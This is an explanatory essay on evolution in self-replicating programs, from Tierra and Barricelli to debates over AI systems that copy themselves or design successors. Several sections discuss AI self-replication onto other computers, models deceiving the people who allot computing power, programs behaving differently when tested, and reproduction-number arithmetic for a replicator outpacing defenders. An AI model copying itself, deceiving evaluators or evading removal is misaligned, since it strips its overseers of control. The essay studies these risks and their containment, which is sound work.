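These results are good evidence that programs adapted to a varied network. The repair was a useful, though accidental, experiment because it changed whether sensing survived. The results are weaker evidence of coevolution because Ray did not separate the effects of crowding by other programs from the effects of the computers' owners.

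### How the project ended

The reserve never opened on the planned scale. On 14 February 1997, someone complained that Tierra was flooding the network, and the team went back to testing inside Ray's institute in Japan. A larger test that August showed that Tierra could account for up to half the traffic into and out of a site. The working sensors of November 1997 evolved on only 60 computers, all at the institute.

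In 1999, Ray and Hart called limited bandwidth their greatest technical problem and hoped to release the network version by the summer of 2000. *Welcome to the Tierra home page* lists a March 2004 release that included it, and still states that the network experiment "has begun", with no notice that it ended. Ray's list of publications includes research papers on the network organisms up to 2003, after which he worked mostly on other subjects.

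The magazine Grow by Ginkgo (2021), which interviewed Ray, reports that the network version faltered because the programs reproduced so fast that bandwidth became too expensive. Bandwidth has since become much cheaper, so a reserve may be practical now. But the tests give little reason to think that more computers alone would have prevented stasis, because the programs evolved one additional tissue and nothing like the explosion of new forms that Ray wanted.

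### Programs as one another's environment

The best evidence for coevolution still comes from the original Tierra, where parasites and resistant hosts each changed which programs could succeed, without anyone having to change the machine.

Barricelli had seen something similar in the 1950s with the numbers that copied themselves along a row of cells. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat these experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Barricelli's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had room for 512 cells. In the version with cooperation, when a number copied itself into a cell that another number had held in the previous generation, it also made a second copy, at a distance set by that other number. For example, if a 5 in cell 10 copies itself into cell 15, which held a −3 in the previous generation,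 the 5 also copies itself into cell 7, three places to the left of cell 10.

Each number's behavior therefore depended on the numbers around it. The groups that formed acquired parasites, but they could also repair damage and exchange parts. Barricelli later had groups play a simple game called TacTix when they competed for the same place. The numbers in each group encoded its strategy, and the winner reproduced. The groups became better players over the generations, decades before the Z80 programs combined copying with arithmetic.

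Coevolution among programs is well supported, but it does not guarantee endless novelty. Tierra stalled even though parasites evolved in it, and Barricelli's groups stopped producing new forms when one set of rules applied everywhere.

### Letting evolution change its own rules

Barricelli got longer-lasting change when he applied different collision rules, which he called norms, in different parts of the row. Ashford and colleagues contrast these norms with BFF's fixed interpreter because the norms define how the numbers interact. The contrast is smaller than it sounds because Barricelli chose all the rules and where they applied. A group came under different rules when it spread into a new area, but no number could alter the rules.

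The computer scientist Lee Spector went further by letting programs control how they vary. In most evolutionary algorithms, a person decides how to mutate and combine programs. Spector's programs build their own offspring, an approach he named autoconstructive evolution. His programming language, Push, keeps different types of data on separate stacks, one of which holds code. When a program finishes, the code left on that stack becomes its child. The child can be a copy, a slightly altered version or something quite different, and it inherits whatever code its parent gave it for making its own children.

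Early results suggested that the way programs made offspring changed substantially as they evolved. This is a case of evolution changing part of its own process, although the Push interpreter stayed the same. One risk is that programs that control their own variation can stop varying, as 12 of Hintze's populations did.

Programs can also change their surroundings without changing any rules, much as beavers do when they build dams. Biologists call this niche construction. In a 2004 model, Tim Taylor let organisms alter the environment that determined their fitness, and found that this could favour organisms with more genes. The organisms could change the state of the environment, but not the rules in Taylor's program that determined how each state affected them.

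### Whether a program has ever changed its own machine

The best candidate for such joint evolution is an accident in network Tierra. Programs could request fresh reports from other computers, and the ancestor did so only when its stored reports were too old. Mutations broke this check, and some programs began sending requests constantly. The number of requests rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold early in evolution.

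The requests probably helped overload the simulators, which lost more than 90% of migrating programs even on a local network. Programs that kept their offspring on the same machine then did better, and both migration and traffic declined. If Ray's explanation is right, the programs altered their environment and their descendants adapted to the change.

The effect went further in early 1997, when self-replicating programs probably disabled part of Tierra, the software that ran them. When about 76 messages were waiting at a computer, the operating system stopped alerting Tierra to new ones, and because of a bug, Tierra never collected messages again. Any program that arrived later was lost. Ray thought bursts of requests from mutants were largely to blame. His team then removed the instruction for sending requests but left the bug in place, and very few computers failed this way.

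This failure meets only part of the standard for changing the machine. The programs very likely caused it, and it lasted until somebody intervened. But Ray did not record the programs adapting to computers that had stopped receiving, and they had triggered a fault that people had left in the simulator rather than rewritten any rule.

People made every deliberate change to the simulator. Ray's team made requests use ten times the computing resources, then had the simulator collect the reports automatically, and finally removed the request instruction. They also introduced the "Apocalypse", which periodically killed every program on a computer so that only programs arriving from other computers could refill it. Each change altered what selection favoured. The programs' behaviour had prompted several of these changes, so the programs and the simulator influenced each other, but only through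 the people who maintained the simulator.

The same is true outside the laboratory. Companies change their software in response to malware, and attackers then change the malware. AlphaEvolve has altered the design of the chips that Google uses for AI, but it does not copy itself, and engineers decide what to build. No self-replicating program described so far has redesigned its own hardware or made a lasting change to the instruction set it runs on.

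How much this matters depends on what counts as the machine. Living things do not change the laws of chemistry either, but they can change the machinery that reads their genes, because genes encode that machinery and mutations can alter it. A fair test would require no more of programs than the ability to change how their own code is read.

By that standard, Hintze's replicators have made a small start. In one lineage, the model that copied the genome lost its attention layer, and descendants then evolved with the simpler copier. But Python interpreted the genome the same way throughout, and the box still ran every step. A stronger case would be a population that evolved a new instruction, passed it on, and came to depend on it.

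## How far the autonomy could go

No self-replicating program has yet redesigned the machine it runs on, and the language models that spread between computers did so on computers researchers had prepared. Opinions differ on how long replicators will depend on people in these ways. The disagreement is mostly about who will select the replicators and what that selection will favour.

### Why some people expect more independence

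Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who took part in Google's experiments with BFF, makes the most general argument. His recent books treat life as a form of computation, and argue that replication and growing complexity follow naturally from it. Code that copies itself outlasts code that doesn't, and replicators that merge can do things neither could alone, so he expects complexity to keep rising. Google's experiments support his claim about replication, except in SUBLEQ, but the follow-up study weakened the case that mergers drive complexity.

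In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, starts instead from competition between companies and between armies. He argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The systems vary because users want different ones for different jobs. Traits carry over because developers build new systems by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones. The more useful systems then spread. None of this requires a system to copy itself. He gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread, Internet Explorer fell out of use, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same base as Chrome.

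Hendrycks's other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and competition will push other companies to imitate it. As people hand over more decisions and AI systems begin to design their successors, human intentions have less influence. Hendrycks calls this scenario speculative. He suggests countermeasures such as constraints on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

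In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning in PNAS about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra was a small, enclosed ecosystem of this kind, and it produced parasites that nobody had planned.

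*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why Müller's team expects breeders to have trouble keeping control. Imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. People also select AI systems for intelligence, which may help a system deceive them, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect control. Even a system without intelligence can be dangerous, as the rabies virus has none and still manipulates the mammals it infects.

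### Breeding or wild evolution

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions require some variants to leave more descendants than others, but this difference can come from a breeder's choices or from the environment. Selfishness is common in nature, where nobody chooses, but dog breeders have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience. So AI systems that meet Lewontin's conditions won't necessarily become selfish. Hendrycks's own example of Chrome fits this objection, because the browser spread by suiting its users.

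Boudry and Friederich consider something domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Current AI systems meet this test, since developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, because an army could select them for lethality, as people have bred some dogs to fight. A system would "go feral" if it copied itself without human supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems would be very dangerous. Even then, selection might not be blind, because an intelligent system could plan its own descendants.

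Müller's team finds the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. Many people already share control over how models reproduce, because anybody can copy and modify an open-weight model, and some of these people may select for traits that the developer tried to remove. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that selection by many people is still selective breeding, as when medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central plan. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

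The point about farmers is fair, but the chess comparison doesn't help much, because a chess program can only choose moves. People want AI agents that are good at operating computers, and Palisade's experiments showed that this skill also lets a model install copies of itself on other computers.

The two sides also disagree about testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also had only behaviour to go on for thousands of years. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works.

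Ofria's trouble with Avida gives Müller's team some support. His programs had no goals, but the test used to select survivors favoured programs that behaved differently when tested. AI companies also use tests to choose which models to release. However, the effect in Avida came from a large population over many generations, and companies choose among far fewer models.

The copies in Palisade's experiments were not under selection, although Müller and colleagues also cite those experiments as a sign that the danger is close.

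The two sides agree more on policy than their titles suggest. Both favour a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and both think the debate about AI risk pays too much attention to the threshold of human-level intelligence, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes. Müller's team invokes the precautionary principle and wants regulation now, but Boudry thinks this principle often does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels.

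Boudry expects that somebody will eventually release a feral replicator, by accident or on purpose. He thinks defenders would probably contain it, as they have contained computer viruses for decades. That record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a replicator that improves on its own, because people wrote nearly all the improvements to those viruses.

### A theory of programs that design their successors

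In biology, mutations are mostly small and random, and a later one can reverse an earlier one. An AI system that designs its successor, however, may change nearly everything at once. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore represents evolution as a tree in which each program branches into the successors it might design, and no branch leads back to an earlier program.

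The model has two ingredients. Q(m, n) is the probability that program n, when it designs a successor, designs program m. The fitness f(n) is the amount of computing power that people allot to n's descendants. If y(n) is the amount of program n in one generation, the amount of program m in the next is

y′(m) = the sum, over all programs n, of Q(m, n) × f(n) × y(n)

The programs determine Q, and people determine f.

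A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, not on its own fitness alone. The lineage exponent is the factor by which its whole line of descendants grows per generation, as a geometric mean over the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After four generations, A's line has grown to 3 and B's to 1.5³, or about 3.4. After 20, B's line makes up more than 99.8% of the total. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents on a similar principle.

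Harris first shows that fitness need not rise, because the basic model allows each program to design a worse one. But average fitness approaches the highest level that any line can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all exact copies too.

For example, suppose the highest fitness is 10 and η is 10%. Locked copies of the best program multiply tenfold in each generation. At least a tenth of unlocked programs' offspring are locked, so the unlocked population can grow at most ninefold. Locked copies of worse programs also grow more slowly than those of the best. In the long run, almost all programs are locked copies with close to the highest fitness, and they design nothing new. Hintze reaches a similar conclusion in arguing that evolution among self-copying models limits itself.

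If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails. A new program can be so successful that it vastly outnumbers all the locked copies made before it, and a large share of its offspring may be useless. Average fitness can then rise without limit while large numbers of failures keep appearing.

Harris also considers programs that can deceive the people who allot computing power. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at deception. A program with 6 points for usefulness and 3 for deception then gets more computing power than one with 8 and 0. Evolution maximizes both qualities if they evolve independently and, as before, fitness is limited and locked copies occur. Harris suggests allotting computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as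 Avida's did.

The theory leaves out communication between programs and the combining of code from separate lines. Its most important assumption is that people decide which lines receive computing power. That assumption fits the Darwin Gödel Machine well, and AI companies reasonably well. The equations would still apply to a replicator that seized its own computers, but f would then depend on how much computing power it could take. People could no longer choose what to reward, so they could not use Harris's remedy.

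### Whether evolution in computers keeps going

Evolution has not lasted long in most artificial systems, although forecasts of ever more capable replicators assume that it will. Tierra and Avida produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but such systems "ultimately peter out", according to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*.

Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 1998. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes how it works:

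1. Count the copies of each type of organism at each moment.
2. Subtract the part that selection did not cause, which leaves the type's adaptive activity.
3. Add up this activity over the type's lifetime, and average the totals across all types.

If a type has 200 copies for 50 time steps, and chance alone would account for 20 of those copies, its total activity is 180 × 50, or 9,000. Bedau's team also tracked diversity, the number of types, and the rate at which new types became active. Evolution counts as unbounded only if new types keep becoming active and either diversity or average activity keeps growing.

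Bedau's team found unbounded activity in the fossil record. Neither Tierra nor Echo, computer scientist John Holland's model of an ecosystem, showed it. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of creatures controlled by evolving neural networks, was the first artificial system to do so.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls this test the best method available, but points out that its statistics do not show whether new activity builds on earlier inventions or merely recombines them. A system could therefore pass without its organisms becoming much more capable. Researchers still have no agreed definition of open-ended evolution, and a newer set of measures called MODES applies only to certain systems, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025).

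*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau in complexity, and this has changed little since the 1990s. Language models might help them avoid this, because they can propose large changes that work. But the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for only 80 cycles, too few to show whether its progress would level off. A search that relies on one fixed model may also stall once it has tried what that model can suggest.

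A plateau in evolution would limit the abilities replicators could develop, but they could still spread widely. The Internet Worm of 1988 clogged thousands of machines without evolving.

### What a replicator needs in order to spread

A population of replicators grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. If a copy makes a attempts in its lifetime, and each produces a lasting copy with probability p, then

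R = a × p

Palisade's best self-copying model succeeded in 33% of attempts. At that rate, a copy would produce an average of 0.99 new copies in three attempts and 1.32 in four. For the population to grow, each copy would therefore have to survive long enough for four attempts. At 50 minutes per attempt, the pace of Palisade's chain, this would take three hours and 20 minutes. The population would then double about every two and a half generations.

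A replicator with an R above one can still fail through bad luck, especially at the start. If every copy makes exactly four attempts, a line that begins with a single copy has about a 45% chance of dying out.

The 33% does not apply to the internet, because Palisade had prepared the targets. On a real network, p also depends on the chance that a target has a flaw the agent can exploit, a processor able to run the model, and no defenders watching. If one target in 100 met these conditions, p would fall to 0.33%, and a copy would need 304 attempts instead of four. The experiment did not estimate the real share. An agent might improve its odds by scanning for suitable machines first, but the owners of expensive processors may guard them more carefully.

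Removing copies limits how many times each one can try to replicate. Suppose each attempt takes the 28 to 51 hours that Zhou and Freeman estimated for a small model on household devices, and defenders remove copies steadily at the pace of the Mirai quarantine, 92% in 14 days. An average copy could then finish about four attempts at 28 hours each, but only about two at 51 hours. At a 33% success rate, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, would be about 1.4 with 28-hour attempts and 0.7 with 51-hour attempts. The inputs come from different experiments, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that less than a doubling of the time per attempt could decide whether a replicator spreads or dies out.

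The cost of computing affects how long a copy survives and how many offspring it can produce. A copy on a stolen computer uses the owner's electricity and slows the owner's work, so the owner is more likely to notice it. A copy that rents a computer has to earn the rent. At $2 an hour, for example, it would have to earn $48 a day before it could pay for any offspring.

Defenders do not have to catch every copy. If R is 1.32 without their efforts, stopping 1 − 1/1.32, or about 24%, of new copies brings it down to one, and stopping slightly more makes the population shrink. If R is 10, they need to stop more than 90% to shrink the population. Müller's team wants human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". That is a sensible aim before a release, but containment afterwards requires less.

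Partial control does not always lead to resistance. *Diagnostic testing and the evolution of detection avoidance by pathogens* presents mathematical models of infectious disease in which testing must exceed a certain level before it favours pathogens that evade it. In one model, no amount of testing favours evasion if isolation is ineffective enough. The risk from a self-replicating program also depends on whether its copies inherit changes. If a variant escapes detection and passes on the change, its descendants may have a much higher R, whereas defenders facing exact copies have the same program to recognize each time.

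### Observations that would show greater autonomy

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Regulators would check whether the system can start new copies, whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist, and how such changes arise. They would also check what selects among the versions and what access the system has to computers and services. The proposal would bar developers from releasing agents that acquire cloud computers by themselves or deploy themselves unsupervised.

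These checks identify systems that might evolve. A system could meet all of them and still disappear within a day, so evidence of greater autonomy would have to come from what replicators actually do:

| Observation | What would count | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| It persists unattended | For months, new copies replace the ones that people remove, on computers that nobody prepared | A chain of a few hops between test machines |
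| It obtains its own resources | It finds or pays for computing power, and so do its offspring | Researchers or criminals supply the machines |
| It does not depend on one supplier | It survives after a company closes its accounts or withdraws its model | Its model runs only on a company's servers |
| It improves by inherited variation | Later copies outperform the original because of changes they inherited | People release a better model, or some identical copies have better luck |
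| It goes on improving | New abilities build on earlier ones over many generations | It copies itself faster and then levels off |

It would be hardest to show that the programs had improved through inherited variation, because a later copy might do better simply by reaching easier targets. Researchers could run the ancestor and a descendant on the same isolated computers, then transfer the inherited changes to the ancestor. If the ancestor also improved, the changes were responsible. Lenski's team did the reverse in Avida, removing instructions from a program that had evolved to perform the logic function EQU and checking whether it still could.

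Such a test requires knowing which copy descended from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model versions. If nobody supervised the replicator, investigators would have to infer its ancestry from captured copies, as biologists do with viruses.
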